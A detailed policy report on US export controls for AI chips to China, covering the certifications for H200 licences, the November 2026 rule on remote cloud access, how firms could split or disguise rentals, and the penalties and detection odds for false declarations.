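*New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that BIS has no reliable way to check any of this. An American customer whose order is late might complain, but would have to show that a Chinese order caused the delay. A foundry knows how it divides its capacity but has no reason to report it. McGuire concludes that the rule would block most or all exports if BIS applied it faithfully, and would address none of the original security concerns if BIS applied it loosely.

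### What a laboratory can catch

The ninth certification is the only one that requires testing by an outside laboratory. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, carry out the tests there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It confirms the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity, and the speed of its connections to other chips. BIS allows the laboratory to test a representative sample of its own choosing instead of every chip.

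Suppose that a fraction *f* of a large shipment is off-specification and the laboratory picks *n* chips at random. Each chip it picks has a probability of 1 − *f* of being sound, so the chance of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips in a large shipment are off-specification, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. The chance is slightly higher for a small shipment, at about 65% if ten chips in a thousand are off-specification.

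| Share of chips off-specification | 10 tested | 100 tested | 300 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% |

Rare faults, for which these odds look poor, matter least here, because an exporter that wanted to sell China forbidden chips as H200s would gain little by hiding ten of them among a thousand. If it mislabelled the whole shipment, the laboratory could find out by testing one chip.

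The formula assumes that the test detects every bad chip. A dishonest designer might use software to slow a chip during the test and restore its speed later. The exporter must explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, which would help a laboratory notice an honest redesign but not a deliberate trick.

BIS also sets no minimum sample size. The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that tests ten chips could win business by charging less than one that tests 300. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time, for any reason. Exporters that use that laboratory then lose case-by-case review until they find another. This gives exporters a reason to avoid laboratories that BIS distrusts, but a similar threat did not keep the auditors in Gujarat honest.

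The testing also serves to make the chips subject to a US import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips must enter the United States to reach the laboratory. On 14 January, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of the H200 and the MI325X. CNAS suggests that this route lets the government collect a share of the Chinese sales despite the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

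### Relaying the buyer's word

Under the seventh certification, an exporter "verifies" several promises about a buyer that rents out its chips, but BIS lets the exporter do this through the buyer. For example, Nvidia can ask Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, whether it will keep the promises, and then pass the answer on to BIS.

One promise is that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user the exporter did not disclose on the licence, unless BIS agrees. Weights are a computer file, which an employee can copy without leaving a trace outside the company. Outsiders cannot check a random sample of the copies, as the laboratory does in its tests, because they have no list to sample from.

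A company could also break this promise publicly. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the certification would require Alibaba to get BIS's permission before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s. Officials would see the publication immediately, but they would still have to prove which chips Alibaba had used.

Exporters also promise that barred parties will get no remote access, even indirectly, to the chips or to any algorithm trained on them. If a Chinese cloud company trains a public chatbot on H200s, an army officer using it from a private account may break the promise. The exporter can't see the officer's login, and the cloud company may not know who he is.

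CNAS doubts that Chinese companies would refuse the army even if they recognised it, since Chinese law requires firms to assist military and security organisations. An exporter's certification can't override that law. A licensed buyer could also profit greatly from reselling the chips. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a November 2026 Reuters report carried by CNA, cites an offer of more than $900,000 for a server with eight H200s in mainland China. That is over $110,000 per chip, compared with the price of about $27,000 that Reuters had reported a year earlier, though some of the difference pays for the rest of the server.

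IAPS argues that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips arrive. BIS can't switch them off, and a buyer that already has hundreds of thousands may not mind losing the right to buy more. This argument is less convincing when buyers receive their chips in small batches, because they still have future deliveries to lose. But BIS can only withhold a delivery if it learns that the buyer has broken a promise.

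Some of the buyers also commented on the conditions in advance. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that BIS had shared its proposed licence conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba and ByteDance for their views, according to a committee summary described in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The Chinese companies suggested edits, and Teter explained their position to US officials. It is unclear whether BIS accepted any changes. The Commerce Department defended the discussions as longstanding practice. Consulting a buyer can reveal conditions that the buyer could never meet, but it can also show a company that intends to evade the conditions what officials plan to require.

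Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays a Semafor report that Teter called one proposed condition a deal-killer. The condition would have required sellers to know who the cloud customers were before shipping. This second-hand account suggests that Nvidia found it much harder to vouch for its customers' customers than for its own chips.

### Has BIS checked the certifications?

In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) promises to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the nine certifications. BIS does not say which elements are relevant or how often it will check them, and there is little public evidence that it has checked any. When reporters questioned the programme in November 2026, BIS pointed to the conditions it had imposed and said it reviewed applications carefully. The published accounts of its replies include no example of a certification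 it checked after granting a licence.

The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which reprints a New York Times investigation, describes two recently created companies that BIS cleared to assemble H200s into servers. At the address New Matrix gave in a Beijing industrial park, reporters found an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Its owners have ties to Wise Road, a private equity fund on the US Entity List. Maginfra had a small locked room with a few empty desks, and it shares staff and patents with Inspur, a server maker also on the list.

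This doesn't prove that anyone signed a false certification. A new company may not have moved into its office, and the blacklist does not always cover companies with ties to a blacklisted firm. The reporters did not trace any chips to a military user. But visiting an address is one of the easiest checks available, and neither visit suggested that BIS had looked closely at these companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* gives a possible reason. Three people told its reporters that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

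According to Khaleej Times, Reuters found that a Chinese university with close links to the army had bought H200s in October 2026 although it was on a US export blacklist. If the chips came from a licensed shipment, the purchase contradicts the fourth certification. They could also have come through smugglers, in which case exporters may not have certified anything about the university.

The fourth certification can be true even when the buyer has military ties. BIS approved chips for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has identified as having such ties. The exporter certifies only that the deal involves no "military end users" as the EAR define them. The Pentagon's list is separate, and being on it does not necessarily make a company a military end user under the EAR.

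### Many licences, few deliveries

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and MI325Xs for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications, according to a congressional report described in Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia and AMD had asked for more than 3.4 million, so BIS approved about a quarter. The total is close to CNAS's estimate of the cap, so BIS may have been enforcing it, but the estimate is rough enough that the match could be a coincidence.

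Hardly any of these chips reached China at first. Reuters' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported on 14 May that around ten companies had permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but that Nvidia had delivered none. Chinese firms had held back after guidance from Beijing, which wanted them to buy domestic chips. In July, Kessler told Congress of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reported that Beijing allowed the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August.

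Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason, according to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. BIS had restricted remote access to chips abroad the day before, but that rule did not withdraw the H200 licences. Nvidia later confirmed that it had stopped despite having approvals.

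It is unclear how many chips reached China. CNA reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. At $27,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales would account for only about 89,000 H200s, and Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* notes that this figure also includes other chips from the same family. Nvidia's sales in the previous quarter were too small to explain the gap. Nvidia may not have counted the stored chips as sold, or the estimate, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

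The small number of deliveries is weak evidence of whether the certifications worked, because Beijing held up the chips for its own reasons after BIS had approved the sales. If Beijing had welcomed the H200, Chinese companies could have received hundreds of thousands of chips under the same certifications.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

Supporters of the sales have mostly defended the policy as a whole rather than the individual certifications. In a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, Kessler argued that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology industry. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said sales would discourage Chinese rivals such as Huawei from working harder to catch up. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), written before the rule, argued that the earlier ban had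 suited Beijing by pushing Chinese companies towards domestic chips, and that the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

If those arguments are right, the certifications don't need to stop every misuse. Keeping Chinese companies dependent on American technology might justify letting a few H200s reach the wrong users. Nvidia called the rule a "thoughtful balance", and later pointed out that the review had taken more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. That is a reasonable defence of the licensing process, but it doesn't show that buyers would have complied with the conditions.

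Critics think that even perfect compliance would leave too many chips in China. CNAS calculated that the cap would allow in about twice as much computing power as Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. Critics also regard the promises about users as almost unenforceable. McGuire argues that the Commerce Department has few ways to prove that an exporter knowingly certified something false. The EAR's ban on false certifications is strict, so BIS may not have to prove knowledge, but it would still need evidence from inside a Chinese data centre that the statement was untrue.

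The critics' case is strongest for the fourth and seventh certifications, on barred users and model weights, because the buyer holds nearly all the evidence. It is weaker for the cap, which BIS can check against sales and export records, and for the chips' specifications. CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable", which overstates the problem for the cap and the specifications.

By early December 2026, Congress was close to imposing limits of its own. Eastland, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package. One would bar sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. Another would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

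## What data centres declare about the computing power they rent out

The H200 licences cover chips that go to users in China. A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay in Norway or Malaysia. For years US export rules appeared to allow this, but the November 2026 rule restricts it. BIS can't see who logs in to a foreign data centre, so the rule relies on what customers tell the data centre's operator and what the operator tells its chip supplier.

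### Why renting escaped the rules on shipping

If Example Cloud, the invented Norwegian company, rents time on its chips to a customer in Shanghai, it ships nothing. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's old advice that the EAR did not cover such rentals to an opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS similarly considered that letting a foreigner use a program on an American company's server was not an export, provided the foreigner could not download it.

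Renting computing power became much more attractive to Chinese companies after BIS stopped them from buying the best chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026), and data centres there sold much of the chips' computing power to China. One such supplier was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips.

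BIS has closed most of this gap by regulating the chips instead of the rental. Selling chips to Example Cloud is an ordinary export, and BIS can require a licence for it because of what Example Cloud will do with them. For chips already in Norway, BIS relies on the EAR's definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in an item's use or user even if the item doesn't move. If Example Cloud switches from permitted customers to restricted ones, BIS treats the switch as a transfer that needs a licence.

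Both methods work only abroad. Chips in a data centre in Virginia have not left the United States, and the EAR's definition of a transfer applies only within a foreign country. National Law Review therefore concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from American sites. Under this rule, a Shanghai company that needs BIS's permission to rent a thousand H100s in Norway would not need it to rent them in Virginia.

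### Twelve million TPP in chips

An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP (total processing performance). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) had already restated the headquarters test for companies that buy chips, and the new rule extends the test to companies that rent them.

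It takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, but far fewer of the newer chips. National Law Review calculated these figures:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each | Number needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |

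TPP is a rate, so it doesn't take into account how long the chips are rented. A Shanghai company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a day exceeds it, even though the first company gets about 320 times as much computing done.

It is also unclear how to count several small customers. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from Example Cloud. Each has access to about 1.6 million TPP, but together they have 15.8 million. WilmerHale describes adding up the access of all the restricted companies, which would put Example Cloud over the limit. But BIS's introduction to the rule refers to access by "an entity", in the singular. A cautious data centre would add the customers together, but a worldwide cloud company that did so could pass the threshold with many Chinese customers who each rent very little.

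The threshold applies across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share work and resources as one system, even if their only connection is digital. So a company can't avoid the threshold just by splitting one cluster between two buildings.

A smaller rental can still need a licence under BIS's reading of its 2023 rule if a restricted-country company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. If Example Cloud had only 400 H100s and rented 250 of them to the Shanghai company, the rented chips would total about 4 million TPP. That is well below the new threshold, but the company would be using 62.5% of the data centre's computing power.

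Before the new rule came out, Nvidia had told data centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Following this instruction would meet the older test, but not the new one. An operator with 10,000 H100s could follow it and still rent out 4,900 to Chinese companies, more than six times the number that now triggers a licence.

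### From the customer to BIS

The customer first declares its owners to Example Cloud. Example Cloud checks the answer and gives its supplier information about those checks. The supplier is expected to have enough information to show BIS that it had no reason to suspect a forbidden use. If the sale needs no licence, BIS may never see the records unless it opens an investigation.

The data centre has to find out more about a customer's ownership than the headquarters test requires. According to the passage Holland & Knight quote, it must check whether anyone located or headquartered in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customer. BIS included this to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

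Suppose a Singapore start-up has no parent company, but three people in Shanghai own 60% of it. It might pass a simple headquarters test, but Example Cloud's checks should find the owners. The supplier must then decide whether the start-up is restricted. Holland & Knight think BIS may be stretching "ultimate parent" to include whoever controls a company. The passage gives no minimum shareholding, so a Chinese fund with 2% of the shares would also be an owner. The checks will therefore find many customers with some Chinese ownership, and suppliers will have to judge which ones matter.

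If Example Cloud can't or won't supply the information, the supplier can overcome the presumption of knowledge by resolving the doubt before it ships, for instance by obtaining an outside auditor's report on Example Cloud's customers. It can't rely on a new letter from Example Cloud repeating its assurances, because the problem was that nobody could verify them.

When a supplier ships chips without a licence, its notice to the recipient must mention the 12 million threshold and explain that anyone who uses or transfers the chips to provide restricted companies with more than that must obtain the licence. According to National Law Review, the supplier must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. A careful supplier would ask Example Cloud to sign and return the notice.

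The notice matters most when circumstances change. Suppose Example Cloud buys 2,000 H100s in January and truthfully reports that it has no restricted customers. In June it wants to rent 800 of them to the Shanghai company. Example Cloud must get a licence first. The supplier did nothing wrong, because the rule depends on what the supplier knew at the time of the sale.

An operator's existing customer can also become restricted. If a Shenzhen group buys a Dutch company that already rents 800 chips from Example Cloud, Example Cloud may then need a licence. The Dutch company knows about the takeover long before Example Cloud does, so its contract with Example Cloud should require it to report changes of ownership in advance.

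### Existing customers and the 90-day deadline

Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then may not be enough, since BIS wrote that they "must obtain" the licence within that period. BIS will consider applications case by case.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule does not make clear which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days. For example, a contract signed in October for chips that arrive in December could be hard to classify. Shipments already on their way when BIS published the rule have a separate 30-day grace period.

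WilmerHale points out a more basic problem with these licences, which is that BIS does not identify the prohibition they would lift. If Example Cloud has had the same Shanghai customer since 2024 and changes nothing, it is hard to see what it has transferred. The penalty BIS mentions is "future export restrictions", which it can impose on later shipments without proving that the old rental was illegal. This threat should work on a cloud company that plans to buy new chips every year, but it will work less well on an operator that has all the chips it wants or expects to buy its next ones from Huawei.

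### Reports from five countries, and the position of the UAE

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer will do with them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries. When reviewing licence applications, it will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

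Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports with detailed product information. BIS should be able to see from the reports how many chips American companies are installing in, say, Malaysia. The Vanguard USA reported that Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports. If Malaysia shares that data, BIS could compare it with the suppliers' reports.

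The rule on renting also applies to American-owned data centres. An American company in Malaysia can receive 2,000 H100s without a destination licence, but its supplier needs a licence if the supplier knows that the company will rent 800 of them to a customer in Shanghai. The supplier's monthly report can show that the chips reached an American company, but not who is using them.

The law firm Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as a sixth country with a new licence requirement, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities. But BIS names only the other five, both in its summary of the rule and in its list of changes, and the law firms Greenberg Traurig and WilmerHale list the same five.

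Exporters already needed a licence to ship these chips to the UAE. Mondaq noted in 2025 that the requirement covered most of the Middle East, and it applies to Country Group D:4, which includes the UAE. Holland & Knight may be describing this older requirement with a new exception. An exporter should therefore assume it needs a licence for the UAE, and should rely on the exception for preapproved entities only after finding it in the regulations.

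### The exemption for recommender systems

Online shops and social media companies use large numbers of chips to decide which products or videos to show each user. BIS exempts these "commercial recommender systems" because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. BIS mentions no conditions in its summary of the rule, but Holland & Knight cite section 744.24(b)(2), which lists what an online report must contain. WilmerHale and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) also describe reporting to BIS as a requirement, so the exemption depends on another declaration.

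The definition covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. WilmerHale understands this to exclude systems that generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) interprets it more strictly, as excluding any system that incorporates a generative model. The two readings differ for a shop that uses a language model only to interpret product descriptions before ranking the products, because its system contains a generative model but generates nothing for the customer to read.

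Exclusive use is also hard to verify. A Chinese shopping company could rent 5,000 chips, use them for recommendations during the day and train a chatbot on them at night. Example Cloud would see that the chips were busy, but might not know what they were running unless it inspected the customer's software.

### Three ways to divide or disguise a rental

In the first invented case, a Shenzhen company rents 500 H100s from Example Cloud in Oslo and another 500 in Bergen. Each site has 2,000 chips, so the company is not the main user of either. Each half of the rental comes to 7.9 million TPP. If the sites are linked, the total is 15.8 million TPP and the rule applies. If they share no work or resources, each half is below the threshold, so neither needs a licence under this rule.

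Example Cloud can check its own network plans, but the customer could join the two halves by running software at both sites that exchanges results over the internet. Training would be slower, but the two apparently separate rentals could work as one system. Example Cloud might notice unusually heavy traffic between the sites without reading the data. If the Shenzhen company instead rented the second 500 chips from a competitor, neither operator would know about the other half, so only the customer could give a complete answer.

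In the second case, Example Cloud rents 2,000 H100s to a genuine Singapore reseller, which rents 800 of them to a company in Hangzhou. The rule covers indirect access, so the Hangzhou rental of 12.7 million TPP counts. Example Cloud could truthfully declare that its customer is Singaporean, but it also needs to know who the reseller's customers are, who owns them and how many chips each one uses.

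The reseller may have an innocent reason to keep its customer list secret, such as fear that Example Cloud will poach its clients. It might offer to confirm only that its restricted customers use fewer than 758 chips. But the Hangzhou company could rent 400 chips from this reseller and 400 from another in the same data centre. Both resellers' statements would be true, yet the total of 800 would exceed the threshold. Example Cloud therefore has to collect names or figures from every reseller and add them up. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to this information.

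In the third case, a South Korean developer rents 1,500 H100s from Example Cloud to train a model for a retailer in Hangzhou. Nobody in China logs in, and no Chinese company owns any part of the developer. BIS still counts the computing power as provided "for" the retailer. Even a perfect ownership check would miss this, because the relevant fact is in the contract between the developer and its client. Example Cloud has to ask who the developer is working for. If the developer and the retailer both lie, Example Cloud may have no other evidence, since the retailer pays the developer and not the data centre.

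BIS also wants exporters to consider customers that provide models to restricted companies. This could cover a developer that trained a model for its own use and later sold a copy to a Chinese company. Read very literally, it might even cover a developer that published its model for anyone to download. BIS may not intend that, but a data centre can't write a clear question for its customers until it knows what counts as "providing" a model.

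The table lists the fact behind each declaration and who is best placed to hide it.

| Declaration | Fact it depends on | Who could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| A customer tells the data centre that it is not restricted | Where its ultimate parent is headquartered and who controls it | The customer, for instance by using nominee shareholders |
| A data centre tells its supplier that it is below the threshold | Each customer's share of the chips, and whether sites are linked | The data centre, or a customer that links the sites itself |
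| A reseller tells the data centre who uses its capacity | Its complete customer list | The reseller, or another reseller that rents from it |
| A developer tells the data centre that a model is not for a restricted company | Its contract and who receives the model | The developer and its client |
| An exporter reports a recommender system to BIS | What the chips run at all times | The customer that runs the software |
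| A supplier reports a sale to an American company in one of the five countries | The buyer's real ultimate parent | The buyer |

In all but one of these cases, the customer or someone further down the chain can hide the fact from an honest data centre. The exception is the split of chips between customers at a single site, which Example Cloud needs to know to run its business. BIS could compare Example Cloud's declaration of the split with its billing records. This is a good check on a careless operator, but a dishonest one could falsify the records because it keeps them itself.

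### Earlier attempts to identify cloud customers

In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks for customers of American cloud companies. The companies would have to determine which users were foreign and keep those users' names, addresses, payment details and phone numbers, as well as the IP address and time of each login. If a company learned that a foreign customer might be training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, it would have to report the customer to the department.

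The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the proposal in *Department of Commerce "Know Your AI Customer Rule" Must Protect Privacy*. It argued that the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law, forbids cloud companies to disclose some of this information without a subpoena or similar legal order. It also warned that collecting so much data might break European privacy law. American users would also have had to hand over documents to show that they were not foreign. The proposal's fate is unclear. It would have covered rentals at American sites, which the November 2026 rule leaves out.

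The two schemes also collect different facts. A record of each login is evidence of what a customer did, though the customer can disguise its location. The November rule focuses on ownership, so it should reveal that a Norwegian customer is a subsidiary of a Shanghai company even if every login comes from Oslo.

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule instead limited how many chips a buyer could receive. It would have let exporters send each customer up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. If a customer bought from several exporters, none of them could work out the total from its own sales, so they would have had to rely on the customer's word. The new threshold of 12 million TPP is less than half that allowance, but it covers only the computing power rented to restricted customers. A data centre can now buy any number of chips without coming under the rental rule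 if it keeps those customers below the threshold.

When BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it published guidance on renting out computing power. Mondaq reports that BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a data centre would use their chips to train models for Chinese companies, because the models might help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also advised exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. By comparison, the 758 H100s that now trigger a licence requirement would draw only about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and other equipment.

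### The Remote Access Security Act and the objections

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit power over remote access. Michael Lawler, the Republican who introduced the Remote Access Security Act, told Congress that the existing physical controls did not cover remote access (Associated Press, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). The House passed the bill "by an overwhelming majority" in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

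BIS had supported the bill, from which WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the authority to impose every part of the rule without one. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion could also reasonably argue that it had no warning of BIS's broad reading of the 2023 rule.

BIS has a better case for new sales than for chips that Example Cloud bought years ago and has rented to the same customer ever since. It has long required licences for goods because of how the buyer will use them, and a supplier that ships chips to Norway today knows the conditions. If a court rejected BIS's power over the older rentals, the duties on suppliers might well survive, because they apply to an ordinary export.

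China's government objected the day after BIS released the rule. Its foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The ministry also claimed that the rule broke understandings between the two governments, and promised "necessary measures". Governments of countries that host data centres could also suffer for incorrect declarations by private companies there, because BIS has warned that it may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tougher chip licensing.

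Cloud companies could lose customers and revenue, and may have to interrupt services while they wait for licences. The rule will also require some of them to ask for information that their customers consider confidential. The companies can send BIS formal comments until 18 January 2027, but must comply in the meantime.

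## Penalties, detection and the smuggling cases

BIS can't see inside most of the warehouses and data centres that hold American chips, so it relies partly on signers being afraid to lie. How much they have to fear depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught.

### The law on false declarations

The EAR's ban on false or misleading statements covers certifications, and it also applies to anyone who conceals an important fact or lies to investigators. A cloud company that deceives its supplier can be responsible for what the supplier then tells BIS.

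Signers also have to keep their statements up to date, because under BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* a certification remains in effect after the day of signing. If an exporter certifies in January that a buyer has no military customers, and learns in March that the buyer has taken one on, it must tell BIS in writing immediately. Keeping quiet would break the rule even though the January statement was true. The duty begins when a "reasonably prudent person" would realise that an important fact had changed or might change, so the exporter can't wait for proof.

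Congress included a narrower version of this duty in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law that authorises the EAR. The Act requires updates only from people who made their statements to the Commerce Department, a limit the EAR's version lacks. Read literally, the EAR's version could require a Norwegian data centre to write to BIS about a promise it made only to its supplier.

Officials can punish a false declaration under the Act or under a much older law against lying to the government:

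| Type of case | What officials must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Civil case under the Export Control Reform Act | The statement was false or misleading | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, for each violation |
| Criminal case under the same Act | The person broke the rules willfully | A $1 million fine and, for an individual, 20 years in prison |
| General false-statements offence | The person lied knowingly and willfully about something important, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction | Five years in prison and a fine |

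The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls sets the fixed part of the civil maximum at $300,000. Inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists export control penalties among those normally adjusted every year. But in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, Vought (2026), the head of the White House budget office, told agencies to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left officials without the price data they needed. The fixed amount matters only for small sales, because the maximum for any sale above about $187,000 is twice the sale's value. Eight H200s at $27,000 each cost more than that.

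The general offence of making a false statement is in the U.S. Code's *Statements or entries generally*. The maximum fine for an individual is at least $250,000, according to the Justice Department's *False Statements*. Prosecutors can use this law against someone who lies to an export officer, but they must prove the person knew the statement was false. BIS doesn't have to prove this in a civil case.

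A company that depends on American chips may fear losing its supply more than a fine. BIS can issue a denial order, which bars a company from taking part in any trade covered by the EAR and bars everyone else from dealing with it in that trade. After certain criminal convictions, the order can last up to ten years and extend to related companies. To stop an imminent violation, BIS can issue a temporary order for up to 180 days without hearing the company's side first. A criminal court can make a convicted exporter forfeit the goods and the gross proceeds of the sale, which may be far more than the profit.

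A firm that discovers its own false statement can reduce its penalty by reporting it. BIS counts the report as voluntary only if it arrives before officials have learned of the problem from another source and begun to investigate. A firm that finds a significant violation and decides not to report it can expect a heavier penalty. But reporting doesn't guarantee leniency, since BIS may still refer the case to criminal prosecutors.

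### What a signature adds to a case

Sending controlled chips to China without a licence is illegal, whether or not anyone signs a false statement. But to send someone to prison under the Export Control Reform Act, prosecutors have to prove that the person broke the law willfully. A signed declaration makes willfulness easier to prove because it records what the company claimed on a particular day. An executive who names a Malaysian company as the final user, then asks a day later which Chinese city the servers should go to, will find it hard to claim he misunderstood.

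The signature also gives investigators a named person to question. A junior employee who signed on a manager's instructions may tell them so rather than take the blame. If the signer believed the false statement, though, the signature doesn't prove that he intended to deceive, and investigators have to find out who gave him the false information.

Prosecutors can use a false declaration as evidence of other crimes without charging it separately. In March 2026 they charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The evidence for those charges includes the false end-user documents. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes encrypted messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them.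 If the messages are genuine, anyone who sent them and also helped prepare the documents knew the documents were false.

### Where US law does not reach

The EAR still apply to American chips after they leave the United States, so a Malaysian trader who sends them on to Shanghai without a licence breaks US law even if he has never visited America. But American police can't arrest him in Shanghai, and may not be able to in Malaysia. Seven months after prosecutors charged Chang, the Taiwanese manager in the Super Micro case, he had still not appeared in court.

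Vendors in China can sell restricted AI chips without breaking Chinese law. GZERO Media reports that public records show Chinese universities and research institutes buying restricted Nvidia chips throughout 2025 and 2026. These buyers had little reason to hide the purchases, since American courts could not easily punish them.

BIS also has less power to gather evidence abroad. It can demand records from anyone subject to the Export Control Reform Act, and a federal court can punish a refusal to obey a subpoena. But this threat is weak against a foreign company with no staff or assets in the United States. The Act lets BIS investigate outside the country only in ways "consistent with applicable law", so its officers usually need the other government's cooperation.

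Other governments can bring their own cases, as Taiwan and Singapore have done. Otherwise, American officials can prosecute the people within reach and try to cut off the supply of chips to the rest.

### When does lying pay?

Suppose a company gains *G* by lying on a declaration. With probability *p*, officials catch it, take away the gain and impose a penalty of *F*. If they don't, it keeps the gain. On average, lying pays if

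(1 − *p*)*G* > *pF*, which is the same as *p* < *G*/(*G* + *F*).

Take a $50 million sale on which the company would gain $10 million. The civil maximum is twice the sale, or $100 million, so the threshold is

10/(10 + 100) = 9.1%.

If the chance of getting caught is lower than that, the company does better on average by lying. The gain from lying should be measured as the extra profit over the best honest alternative. When chips are scarce, a seller could find another buyer, so it gains only the premium that a forbidden customer will pay. That premium can still be large. If it equaled the $50 million sale itself, lying would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeded 33%.

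The threshold also changes with the penalty that the company really expects:

| What happens to a company that gained $10 million and gets caught | Loss on top of the gain | Lying pays unless the chance of detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| BIS imposes the civil maximum | $100 million | 9% |
| BIS settles for a quarter of the maximum | $25 million | 29% |
| BIS imposes the maximum, and suppliers refuse to sell to the company, which costs it $90 million in future profit | $190 million | 5% |
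| The company is a shell with $1 million in assets | $1 million | 91% |

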